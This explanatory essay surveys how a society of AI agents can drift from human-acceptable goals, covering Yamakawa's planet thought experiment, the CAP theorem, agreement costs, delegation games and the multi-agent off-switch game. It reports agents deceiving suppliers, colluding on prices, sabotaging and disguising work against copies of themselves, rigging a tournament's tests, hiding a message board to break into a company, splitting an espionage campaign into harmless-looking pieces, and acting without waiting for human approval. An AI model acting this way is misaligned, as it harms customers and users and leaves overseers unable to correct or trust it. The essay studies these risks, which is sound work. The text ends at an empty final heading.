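# Keeping a society of AI agents aligned with human-acceptable goals when each agent pursues local values

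## What an agent society is and what it means to keep one aligned

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing its surroundings, acting, and observing what changed before acting again. An agent society is a population of such agents that have their own objectives, act autonomously and affect one another. Researchers in AI safety and governance study how such a society can go wrong even when each agent seems well behaved alone, and how people can keep it working for purposes they accept.

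An imaginary city puts AI agents in charge of its supplies and repairs. Delivery agents move food, parcels and medicine. Maintenance agents fix streets and pipes. Purchasing agents order what schools and hospitals need. The city council gives all of them the goal of keeping the city supplied and in working order. This is a common goal, meaning one that people set for the whole population of agents.

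No agent can act directly on a goal that broad. Each one breaks it down into smaller goals that suit its own task, body and surroundings, and the network of sub-goals that results is the agent's local value. A delivery agent comes to care about open roads and free loading bays. A maintenance agent wants roads closed for long enough to dig. A purchasing agent wants large orders, because large orders are cheap. ("Care" and "want" are shorthand for what the agent's choices favour. Nothing here depends on whether it has an inner life.)

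Two further terms, norm and equilibrium, come from the study of human groups. A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that members expect of one another and may enforce. For instance, maintenance agents might announce every closure a day ahead, and delivery agents might stop trading time slots with one that doesn't. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. If every delivery agent books its loading bay an hour early because all the others do, the bays stand empty half the day and everyone is worse off, but an agent that stops booking early on its own loses its place. An equilibrium can be both stable and bad, so waiting for a population to settle down is not a way of keeping it aligned.

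### When a population counts as a society

An agent society is more than several agents running at once. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose four properties that a population needs to count as a society, and argue for each by pointing to systems that lack it.

Each member of an agent society needs its own objective. These objectives can be the same, as with traders who all want profit, but each agent must be able to keep pursuing its own even when that works against the other agents or the whole system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together are a team rather than a society, because none of them has any purpose apart from the joint product. The four agents that beat the video game *Minecraft* in 2026, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, were also a team. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's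 Ender Dragon*, reports that they needed just over a day of cooperative play and about $520 of model usage.

An agent society also needs rules and governance, including limits on what agents may do and see, a way to settle disputes, and consequences for violations. Agents that roam the open internet for their users, bargaining through whatever channel is available, may interact constantly without shared rules. The agents must also be autonomous. Trading programs on financial exchanges are numerous, follow strict rules and have rival profit goals, but they execute strategies that people wrote, so Lee and colleagues count them as a society of trading firms and not of agents. Finally, the population must be large, and its sustained interaction must produce patterns that nobody could infer from the members individually. Three agents haggling over a price are too few. Chatbots that serve billions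 of people are numerous enough, but they form no lasting relationships with one another.

The city's agents are close to the border between a team and a society. They are a very large team as long as they drop any sub-goal that stops serving the city. Once a purchasing agent insists on its bulk discount even though the streets cannot take the lorries, it has an objective of its own in the required sense. Agents would meet this condition sooner if they had separate owners, such as a hospital and a supermarket chain that each deploy their own purchasing agents.

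Lee and colleagues think no existing system has all four properties. One simulation reached 10,000 agents and produced polarisation, but the agents kept cooperative objectives under rules the designers had fixed. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, is also large enough, but its public record does not show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users prompt them to do.

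### The AI Village

The AI Village is a smaller example that is easier to observe. The AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Kozobarich (2026), an outside observer of the project, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents that run eight hours a day.

*How the AI Village works*, by Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, describes the set-up. Each agent is a commercial language model with its own computer, email account and internet access, and the agents talk in a group chat. At each step, the model receives a text containing its situation, current goal, notes and the latest events, then picks one action, such as a click or a message. The server executes the action and the loop starts again. About every 40 actions, the agent writes notes on what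 to remember and starts a new session from them. The organisers usually set a new goal on Monday and then send one to four steering messages during the week.

Most of the goals are shared, some are contests, and in some weeks the agents choose their own. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) covers one such week in December 2025. The agents first wrote elaborate reports on computer bugs that were mostly their own mistakes. After a human gently pointed this out, they built some useful tools.

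The Village is more than 27 separate agents because they act on one another's output. Kozobarich describes how an agent whose notes have lost a detail may invent a plausible one, which other agents then document and use to make decisions. Of the four properties, the Village has a good deal of autonomy, some rules, individual objectives in some weeks, and hardly any scale. Because it is not a controlled experiment, it can show that something happens among agents, but not how often or why.

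### Aligned alone and aligned together

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to a single system. An agent is individually aligned if it behaves as the people responsible for it intend when tested alone. A population of agents is collectively aligned if its joint behaviour and effects stay within human-acceptable limits, meaning the limits that affected people would accept on what agents pursue and how they pursue it. The affected people include those who never deployed an agent and may not know that any are running.

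Suppose every purchasing agent in a city passes its tests by finding the lowest price and staying within its budget. Their wholesaler cuts prices on the first of the month, so they all order that morning. The delivery lorries fill the streets around a hospital, and an ambulance can't get through. An inspector who examined the agents one at a time would find nothing to correct, because each one followed its instructions.

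Loyalty to an owner can even cause conflict between agents. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents for a relief organisation, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All four owners want the aid to arrive, but the relief organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government prefers its own citizens, and the company is concerned with its costs and contracts. Making each agent more loyal to its owner would worsen this conflict.

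Carichon and colleagues separate three meanings of "alignment": completing the assigned task, respecting basic human values, and following a particular user's preferences. They call an agent aligned in a societal setting only if its objectives fit with those of the other agents without compromising the plurality of users' values or humanity's well-being. This is a demanding standard for a single agent, which may have no way of knowing what the others are doing. Lee and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to institutions, meaning the rules, incentives and protocols under which agents interact.

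### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules they took from India, under which drivers pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

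Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and so end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers much more than fighting. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. If many assistants did this, nobody could book dinner.

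Collusion is cooperation that people don't want and that harms someone outside the group. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from margins rather than messages between sellers, but Hammond and colleagues think it strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. Two petrol stations fall far short of a society as Lee and colleagues define it, but drivers still paid more, so the four properties in that definition are a poor guide to when the danger begins.

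Progress will probably affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. More capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

### Peace, success and acceptability

A population of agents might be peaceful, meaning that its agents do not obstruct or fight one another. It might also succeed at the common goal, or stay within human-acceptable limits. Any of these can hold without the other two, though people who talk about a "well-functioning" system tend to conflate them.

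Agents can avoid conflict with one another and still harm the people they serve, as a cartel does. If a city's delivery agents divide the districts among themselves and stop competing, they have no disputes, but prices rise and the poorer districts wait for their medicine.

For success alone, the nearest real example comes from simulated vending machines. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three models that ran rival machines at the same location for a simulated year, each with the aim of making as much money as it could. GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530 on average and the other two with about $8,000. They did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments as a written policy. (The parallel is loose, because each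 model pursued its own profit and not a common goal.)

Agents can behave acceptably and still fail to get their work done. For example, a maintenance agent and a delivery agent might keep cancelling each other's bookings for the same street. Both obey every rule and nobody gets hurt, but the hole isn't repaired and the parcels never leave the depot.

Peace among agents is not always desirable, either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier round of the vending test, in which the competing models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This broke the peace among the agents, but customers benefited from the lower price.

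The most instructive case is a society whose agents get along and succeed at their goal but act in ways people don't accept. This happened in the AI Village on Christmas Day 2025, when the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, in a public code record and sent him a long note of thanks. GPT-5.2 thanked an educational charity. The agents did not conflict with one another, and by their own reading of the goal they were doing well, but Pike was furious. AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, mentions hundreds of unsolicited emails and complaints from other programmers.

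The organisers told the agents to stop, and admitted that people had reacted more negatively than they would have predicted. Binksmith explains that they later required agents to ask for approval before contacting a stranger, which the organisers grant only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. They had found that agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. So neither the agents nor the organisers had known what people would accept until someone outside the project objected.

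All three can also hold at the same time. According to AI Village's account of its first year, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park, with a lot of help from humans in the chat.

### Identical, compatible or within limits

People could try to make the agents' local values identical, make them compatible, or only keep them within limits. The problem goes back to a 2019 thought experiment by Hiroshi Yamakawa about machines that prepare another planet for human settlement.

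If every agent in the city had identical values, they would all weigh roads, batteries and prices in the same way, which would end most disagreements about aims. But agents have local values because they do different jobs, such as repairing a street or delivering a parcel, and identical values would ignore those differences. Identical values would also not be enough, as the example of the two driving models shows, since both were trying to let the ambulance through.

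Agents' values can differ and still be compatible, as long as no agent's pursuit of its own values blocks another's. Yamakawa's "socially acceptable goal", which serves the common goal and in practice conflicts with no other agent's local values, is compatible in this sense. "Society" here means the society of agents, and people influence what is acceptable only through the goal they set at the start, so the Christmas emails would arguably have qualified as socially acceptable.

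Keeping values within limits places the fewest demands on the agents. They may differ, compete and even thwart one another, as firms do, provided that the effects on people stay within the limits. This approach is also the hardest for whoever has to set those limits, notice a breach and act on it. It doesn't guarantee that the agents will avoid conflict or succeed at their tasks, so a council that wants its medicine delivered would still need some compatibility among them.

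## How a shared goal turns into conflicting local values

In Hiroshi Yamakawa's thought experiment, people send a group of AI agents to an unknown planet to make it habitable for human settlers. The agents all share this goal and never lie to one another, but they can still form rival groups that fight over resources. In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, Yamakawa (2019) asked whether a society of AI agents could run stably enough to help keep the peace among humans, assuming all humans share some minimum common value. He set the story on another planet to simplify the structure of human conflicts and to keep readers from judging it by their own histories.

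Limited resources alone don't cause conflict. Yamakawa gives the example of a program that tests many settings for a game-playing AI in parallel to find the best ones. The tests share limited computing power without conflict, because one planner allocates it and the tests have no goals of their own. One way to keep the planet peaceful would therefore be to let one planner make every decision.

### Why each agent plans for itself

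Yamakawa rules out a single planner because it would be slow and fragile. A digging machine in a collapsing tunnel can't wait for instructions from far away. Accidents can also destroy any machine on the planet, so a group that depends on one planner in one place could lose everything at once. The agents therefore spread out, and each one has the common goal and decides how to serve it.

An agent works backwards from the shared goal to the means of achieving it, and then to the means of achieving those. Suppose one agent lands near a glacier. Settlers need water, water has to come from melted ice, and melting ice takes power, so this agent comes to value a steady supply from the nearest power station. Another agent lands on a plain that would suit housing. Settlers need shelter, shelter needs metal, and smelting metal also takes power. Both agents reason soundly from the shared goal, but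 they end up needing power from the same station.

The agents' local values diverge further as each agent learns from its own body, task and surroundings. Coordination also gets harder as the number of agents grows.

### How sub-goals become fixed

An agent that reconsidered its sub-goals every minute would never finish a tunnel. It works better if it keeps them steady for a while, so stability becomes a sub-goal too. But the agent may then go on pursuing a sub-goal after the reason for it has gone. For example, the glacier agent might keep melting ice for weeks after another agent has found a lake.

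Self-preservation appears in much the same way. A machine that often breaks down or gets switched off is of little use, so protecting its body helps an agent do its job, even if it has no fear of death. Most sub-goals end when they are achieved or prove impossible, as with the tunnel, but staying intact, gathering resources and gaining knowledge remain useful for as long as the agent exists. Agents with very different final goals tend to arrive at the same intermediate ones, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Yamakawa warns that these intermediate goals sometimes come to dominate the agent's other goals.

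Yamakawa expects the drive to be weaker in AI agents than in animals, because an agent's software is easy to store, copy and restart in another body. In a later paper on self-sustaining "digital life forms", he adds that a society could pause its members and wake them when it needs them, so they would have little reason to stay active all the time. This removes only part of the problem, because bodies, energy and good sites remain scarce and a paused agent makes no progress on its current task.

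An agent that protects itself only because this serves the common goal should accept being switched off whenever that would serve the goal better. Self-preservation causes trouble when the agent treats it as fixed and stops checking it against the common goal. The argument therefore depends heavily on sub-goals becoming fixed in this way.

### How similar agents become rival groups

In Yamakawa's ideal society, every agent can believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals", which don't conflict with its own, so it has no need to guard against the others. But this belief is hard to justify when everyone's sub-goals keep changing, so agents look for a shortcut. The easiest is to judge other agents by how similar they are to themselves. The same design information probably shaped both an agent's body and its goals, so agents that look alike probably have similar goals. Agents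 in similar surroundings also tend to have similar interests.

Groups of similar agents have few internal conflicts and divide their work efficiently, which gives them an advantage over mixed groups. Each member then does better by becoming more like the rest, and the survival of the group becomes one more sub-goal. (Yamakawa notes that such uniformity leaves a group vulnerable when its environment changes.)

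The groups now have different values and need the same limited resources. Agents start to favour members of their own group and share more information with them, while ignoring or blocking outsiders. Long before any open fight, the groups divert more and more effort from making the planet habitable to attack and defence, even though no agent has given up that common goal.

Yamakawa didn't simulate any of this. The thought experiment shows how conflict could arise from a shared goal, but not how often or how quickly it would. For present-day agents, the weakest step in the argument is probably the inference that agents with similar designs have similar goals. An agent built on a language model gets much of its goal from its instructions, so two copies of the same model can have opposite aims.

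Agents could tell one another their goals instead of relying on appearances. Yamakawa identifies three obstacles to this: unreliable communication, differences in comprehension, and the amount of computation needed to find and resolve conflicts.

### Late messages and the CAP theorem

Suppose the agents keep a shared list of who plans to use what, with one copy at a northern relay station and another at a southern one. A storm cuts the link between the stations. The building agent then asks the southern station whether tomorrow's power is free. The glacier agent may have reserved it at the northern station since the link failed, but the southern station has the same information either way. It can answer and risk being wrong, or wait until the link returns. Better software can't help, because news of a reservation can't reach the southern station while the link is down.

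This is the reasoning behind the CAP theorem, which grew out of an idea the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define a consistent service as one that gives correct answers, as if a single computer had handled every request in order. An available service eventually answers every request. A partition-tolerant service copes with a network that may delay or lose messages between its parts. No service that reads and writes shared data can guarantee all three. A waiting computer can't tell a sufficiently slow message from a lost one, so both have the same effect.

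Yamakawa concludes that agents which must keep working through interruptions have to accept delays in learning one another's goals. Some will act on plans that others have already dropped.

How much this matters depends on the network. Gilbert and Lynch point out that when all the computers are in one data centre, where communication rarely fails, designers can insist on consistency and lose little availability. Designers can also make different choices for different parts of a system. On the planet, agents might keep doing routine digging based on old information but wait for confirmation before they use explosives near another agent's site.

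Agreeing on a single shared plan is harder than keeping a list up to date. As Gilbert and Lynch recount, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take any length of time and even one participant might crash, no procedure can guarantee that the participants will ever agree. Practical systems get around this by assuming that the network will deliver messages promptly for long enough stretches and that fewer than half of the participants will crash.

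### The same goal, understood differently

Even when a message arrives intact, two agents may interpret it differently. Yamakawa attributes this to differences in their bodies, experience and abilities. For instance, if both are told to "keep the river healthy", a dredging agent might remove silt while a water-testing agent might leave it undisturbed.

Language-model agents can fail in similar ways when they share a goal and have no reason to compete. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game with tasks that took at least 50 rounds. The agents had different roles and abilities, and could learn one another's plans only by communicating. The best of four models completed 52.0% of the tasks. Communication broke down, agents confused their roles, and teams lost track of their shared plans. All four models were small or fairly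 old, so the success rate is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Newer models sometimes avoid misunderstandings by working separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared codebase. Agents running on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often proposed changes that clashed and then abandoned them. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes were accepted, but the typical agent hardly edited files that others had written. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared files with a high rate of accepted changes. The games were bad in every case. Dividing a project among agents reduces conflict but loses much of the benefit of working together.

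### Counting possible conflicts

An agent that has received and understood everyone's goals still has to check them against its own. When it finds a conflict, it must change its sub-goals to fit whichever goal has higher priority, or ask the other agent to change. Yamakawa says this takes a great deal of computation but gives no figures.

Suppose 100 agents have 10 sub-goals each. They form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, and each pair requires 10 × 10 = 100 comparisons between one agent's sub-goals and the other's, for a total of 495,000. With 200 agents the total is 1,990,000, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the work. Revisions require more comparisons. In the 100-agent case, an agent that changes a single sub-goal has to compare the new one with the other agents' 990 sub-goals.

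Checking pairs isn't always enough. If three agents each need 40% of a power station's output, any two can run together but all three can't. The same 100 agents form 161,700 groups of three, with 161.7 million combinations of sub-goals to check.

A computer can make half a million simple comparisons in a moment, so these numbers may be less of a problem than they seem. The amount of computing needed depends on the comparison. Checking whether two agents have booked the same hour is trivial, but predicting whether a new dam will eventually dry out someone else's farm could take a long simulation. If each agent only has to consider its ten nearest neighbours, the number of pairs also falls from 4,950 to about 500. In his later paper, Yamakawa argues that digital societies will have enough computing power to coordinate their goals in this way.

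### What agreement costs

More computing power can't eliminate the communication needed to reach agreement. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to measure how much a group of people and AI agents must communicate before they agree on what they value. The final version is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026).

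Nayebi's model has N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, then exchange messages and update those beliefs. They agree on an objective when, with a probability above a chosen level, the scores any two of them expect differ by no more than a small tolerance, ε.

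Nayebi proves that in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum number of bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Precision has a smaller effect, since making the tolerance ten times tighter, from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles the minimum. The formula describes how fast the minimum grows, but it can't be used to calculate how many bits a particular group would need.

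Nayebi also gives a procedure by which ideally rational agents always reach agreement, although the number of messages needed to guarantee it can grow with the seventh power of the number of agents. Agents with limited computing power need far more computation for the same guarantee. Even with two agents, one objective and a very loose tolerance, the number of computational steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Other methods may need much less than this procedure. But Nayebi proves that if agents learn about one another's beliefs by sampling, rare situations can make a vast number of samples unavoidable, because the agents may have to keep sampling until the rare case turns up.

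The lower bound matters for Yamakawa's argument because it applies even to perfectly rational agents that have unlimited computing power and send honest messages. Faster hardware would help agents compare goals, but they would still have to communicate. The result is limited to the worst case, so agents whose beliefs are already close may need little communication to agree. It is also limited to agreement, and agents can have compatible values without agreeing.

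Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives rather than trying to encode all human values. For an agent society, this favours a few shared limits over a complete set of shared values.

### Good faith and a single goal

Yamakawa assumes that the designers have programmed every agent to act in good faith and never pretend, lie or betray. Real agents don't reliably do this. In the vending machine simulation, all three competing models deceived their suppliers. Without good faith, an agent can't simply trust another's statement of its goals. It has to verify the statement, which takes more computation, or go back to judging by appearances.

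Suspicion can also breed more suspicion. In his later paper, Yamakawa compares intelligent agents to states that build up their armies because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. He expects fast digital communication and shared memory to help agents escape this cycle, though he grants that they may not always be enough. They should help when the doubt comes from garbled or missing messages, but they do much less when an agent has a reason to mislead, since a faster channel carries false statements as well as true ones.

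The other large assumption is that all the agents start from one common goal. A third agent could then, in principle, resolve any dispute by asking which sub-goal contributes more to making the planet habitable. Yamakawa's proposed remedy, a distributed goal management system in which agents monitor and arbitrate one another's sub-goals, relies on having this shared standard.

If rival companies own the glacier agent and the building agent, an arbitrator can't settle the dispute by appealing to a goal that both have accepted. Neither agent can end the conflict by changing its own goal, because that decision belongs to its owner. Separate ownership also gives agents a reason to withhold information. A purchasing agent that reveals the highest price its owner would pay is likely to end up paying it.

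*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where simulated users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people.

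The remedies depended on the task. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders. These users wanted ordinary things and were not in conflict with one another, so the results probably understate what happens when owners are rivals. One agent often can't serve everyone, because people may not trust a competitor's agent with their business.

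### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic has also tested what happens when agents receive instructions that can't all be carried out. In each episode, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each had its own computer, and the program ran on a fourth. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for up to four hours. Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the set-up.

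With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Their instructions were ordinary programming tasks that didn't tell them to fight or deceive, and the conflict arose from combining those tasks.

The agents fought even though they were copies of one model. In Yamakawa's story, similar agents trust one another because similar design suggests similar goals. That inference would have been wrong here, because the agents had incompatible instructions despite their identical design. The user an agent worked for would have been a better clue to its goal.

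Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest remained unsettled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

The 98% figure reflects how the episodes ended, not how the agents behaved along the way. In some runs with Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic stresses that more capable models don't automatically coordinate better, because they can also act forcefully more quickly. The agents had enough control over the shared computer to lock one another out, and some of these fights could not have happened in a system with tighter permissions.

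The truces also affected users differently. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted and that they were not facing enemies. They apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a human to step in. This left the decision with people, which is about the best result that incompatible instructions allow. It also kept the agents corrigible, meaning open to correction or redirection by the people responsible for them.

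In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to a tournament that the best-performing version of the program would win. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the codebase, abandoning their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and none had agreed to the contest. A manager responsible for all three users might have ordered a similar tournament, but would also have decided what it measured.

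## Why well-behaved agents can still make a badly behaved group

A safe limit for one agent depends on how many others share the resource. Suppose ten agents draw water from a reservoir that holds 100 units, and each obeys a limit of 12 units. If all ten try to draw their full allowance, they need 120 units and the reservoir runs dry. Lowering the limit to 10 units works only until someone adds an eleventh agent.

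A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. For example, if no agent can delete files from a hospital's database, the group can't either, because every deletion has to come from some member. Staying within a shared reservoir's capacity doesn't compose, because it depends on the agents' total use. Other safety properties don't compose because harmless actions add up to a harmful one, or because agents behave differently once they have to guess what others will do.

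### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

Agents that refuse every request that looks harmful can still carry out an attack together if each agent's piece looks harmless. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the company's model Claude for cyber espionage. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then had other Claude agents carry them out.

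Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, also warns that groups can have dangerous capabilities that none of their members has. The evidence is less clear. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group also generated about four times as much text, and roughly half of its flaws were in code outside the area assigned to the separate agents. Inside that area, the two methods did about equally well for the same amount of work. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws.

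The most dramatic real incident is a poor test of whether agents that behave well alone can behave badly as a group. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board, swapped techniques on it and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Anderson thinks the group made its members' individual failures worse. However, the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals. Mathematical models and controlled experiments give clearer evidence because they can start with agents that behave well alone.

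### Loyal agents that fail to cooperate

In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each send an agent to act for them, and the agents' choices affect one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses these games to separate failures of control, where an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, where the agents don't work well together even if each is loyal.

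In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but it loses 3 points if both cars take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. Suppose each car's scores exactly match its passenger's preferences. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, since it scores 3 rather than 2 if the other car is there, and 6 rather than 0 if it isn't. Both cars take it and score 3. If they had split up, they would have scored 6 and 2, an average of 4. They could take turns on the beach road, but they would need a way to make and keep that agreement.

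Neither car is disloyal or incompetent. Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure the ability to cooperate separately. They call it collective capability, C. For agents that make no individual mistakes, C is 0 if the group does no better than its worst equilibrium and 1 if it reaches the best joint outcome. They prove that if every agent also has exactly its principal's preferences, the principals' average loss compared with the best joint outcome is at most

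(1 − C) × (best average score − average score in the worst equilibrium).

For the cars, this is (1 − C) × (4 − 3), so the passengers lose at most one point each on average. The full formula adds terms for disloyal agents, individual mistakes, and agents that weight the principals' interests differently than the principals' own scores would.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose two companies' agents each decide whether to hold back or press ahead. If both hold back, each company gets 99 points. If both press ahead, each gets 1. If only one presses ahead, its company gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Pressing ahead always earns an agent's company one point more, so two perfectly loyal agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in games like this can come as close as you like to the whole range of possible outcomes. They also construct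 games in which the agents' preferences are almost identical but the only equilibrium is still terrible.

Collective capability is also hard to measure, because watching agents only alone or only together doesn't show how well they would do in the other setting. In the experiments by Sourbut and colleagues, preferences were much easier to estimate than capabilities.

### Sellers that match prices to the penny

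The cars cooperate too little for their passengers' good, but sellers can harm their customers by cooperating too much, and they may not need to communicate to do it.

Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. If they compete only once and have the same costs, the price should fall to cost, because a seller that charges more loses its customers to a slightly cheaper rival. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a repeated version of the game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still colluded by reading a public board of listings and matching one another's prices to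 the penny.

To see why this can work, suppose four sellers buy a product for $10 and sell it for $15 to 100 customers per round. Each serves 25 customers and earns $125. A seller that charges $14.99 instead gets all 100 customers and earns $499, but only until the others respond. If they start a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, the undercutting seller has made $499 in total, while ten rounds at $15 would have earned it $1,250. A seller that expects this response does better by leaving its price alone, and it needs only the public prices to know what the others are doing.

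Each of these agents did what its owner would want, and customers paid higher prices as a result. An inspector could catch the first version by reading the agents' private messages, but the second had no messages to read, and copying a competitor's public price is ordinary behaviour for a shop. More varied sellers might collude less easily, though, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

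### Agents that would each wait for permission

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game to show why an agent might choose to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or shut it down. In the game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or block the action.

Suppose an agent wants whatever the human wants, and thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. Acting immediately is worth +1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is, the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait for the human's decision, since waiting is worth +5 on average when the human approves the good action and blocks the bad one.

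An agent has less reason to wait for the human's decision if it is confident about the action's value, or if it thinks the human makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and +σ²/(2β), where β is larger the more error-prone the human is. For example, when σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and +0.5. It acts without asking if it expects more than that, and switches itself off if it expects less.

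Agrawal and colleagues then ask whether agents that would each wait if alone still wait when they are together. In their main example, two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the payoffs, with the first system's payoff first.

| | Second system acts | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First system acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
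| **First system waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If the other system is switched off, a system gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each system is corrigible alone. Together they have two equilibria. If each expects the other to wait, both wait and get 6. If each expects the other to act, both act and get 3, because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather not wait. This pair isn't corrigible as a group, because in the second equilibrium both systems would rather act than wait.

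The failure is possible but not inevitable. With these payoffs, acting is better for a system only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Mild suspicion wouldn't be enough, though a crisis might produce stronger suspicion.

Corrigibility can break down even without rivalry. Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that share one payoff with the humans and differ only in what they believe. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, corrigibility composes, meaning that agents that would each wait alone also wait together, however many there are.

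But suppose the two actions bring a bonus of 0.15 when both happen. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action adds 0.55 on average. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so it acts without asking, because it expects to lose more from the human wrongly blocking a good action than it would gain from the human catching a bad one. If both agents reason this way, both act without asking.

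In this highly simplified model, the agents choose once, at the same moment, without talking, and their beliefs never change. We can't use it to estimate how often real agents would behave like this, but it does give designers a practical test of what an agent's action adds when the others are also acting. Two agents that each pass when tested alone will probably also pass together if they repair unrelated bridges, but may not if they control the same power grid.

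### Better business and worse ethics

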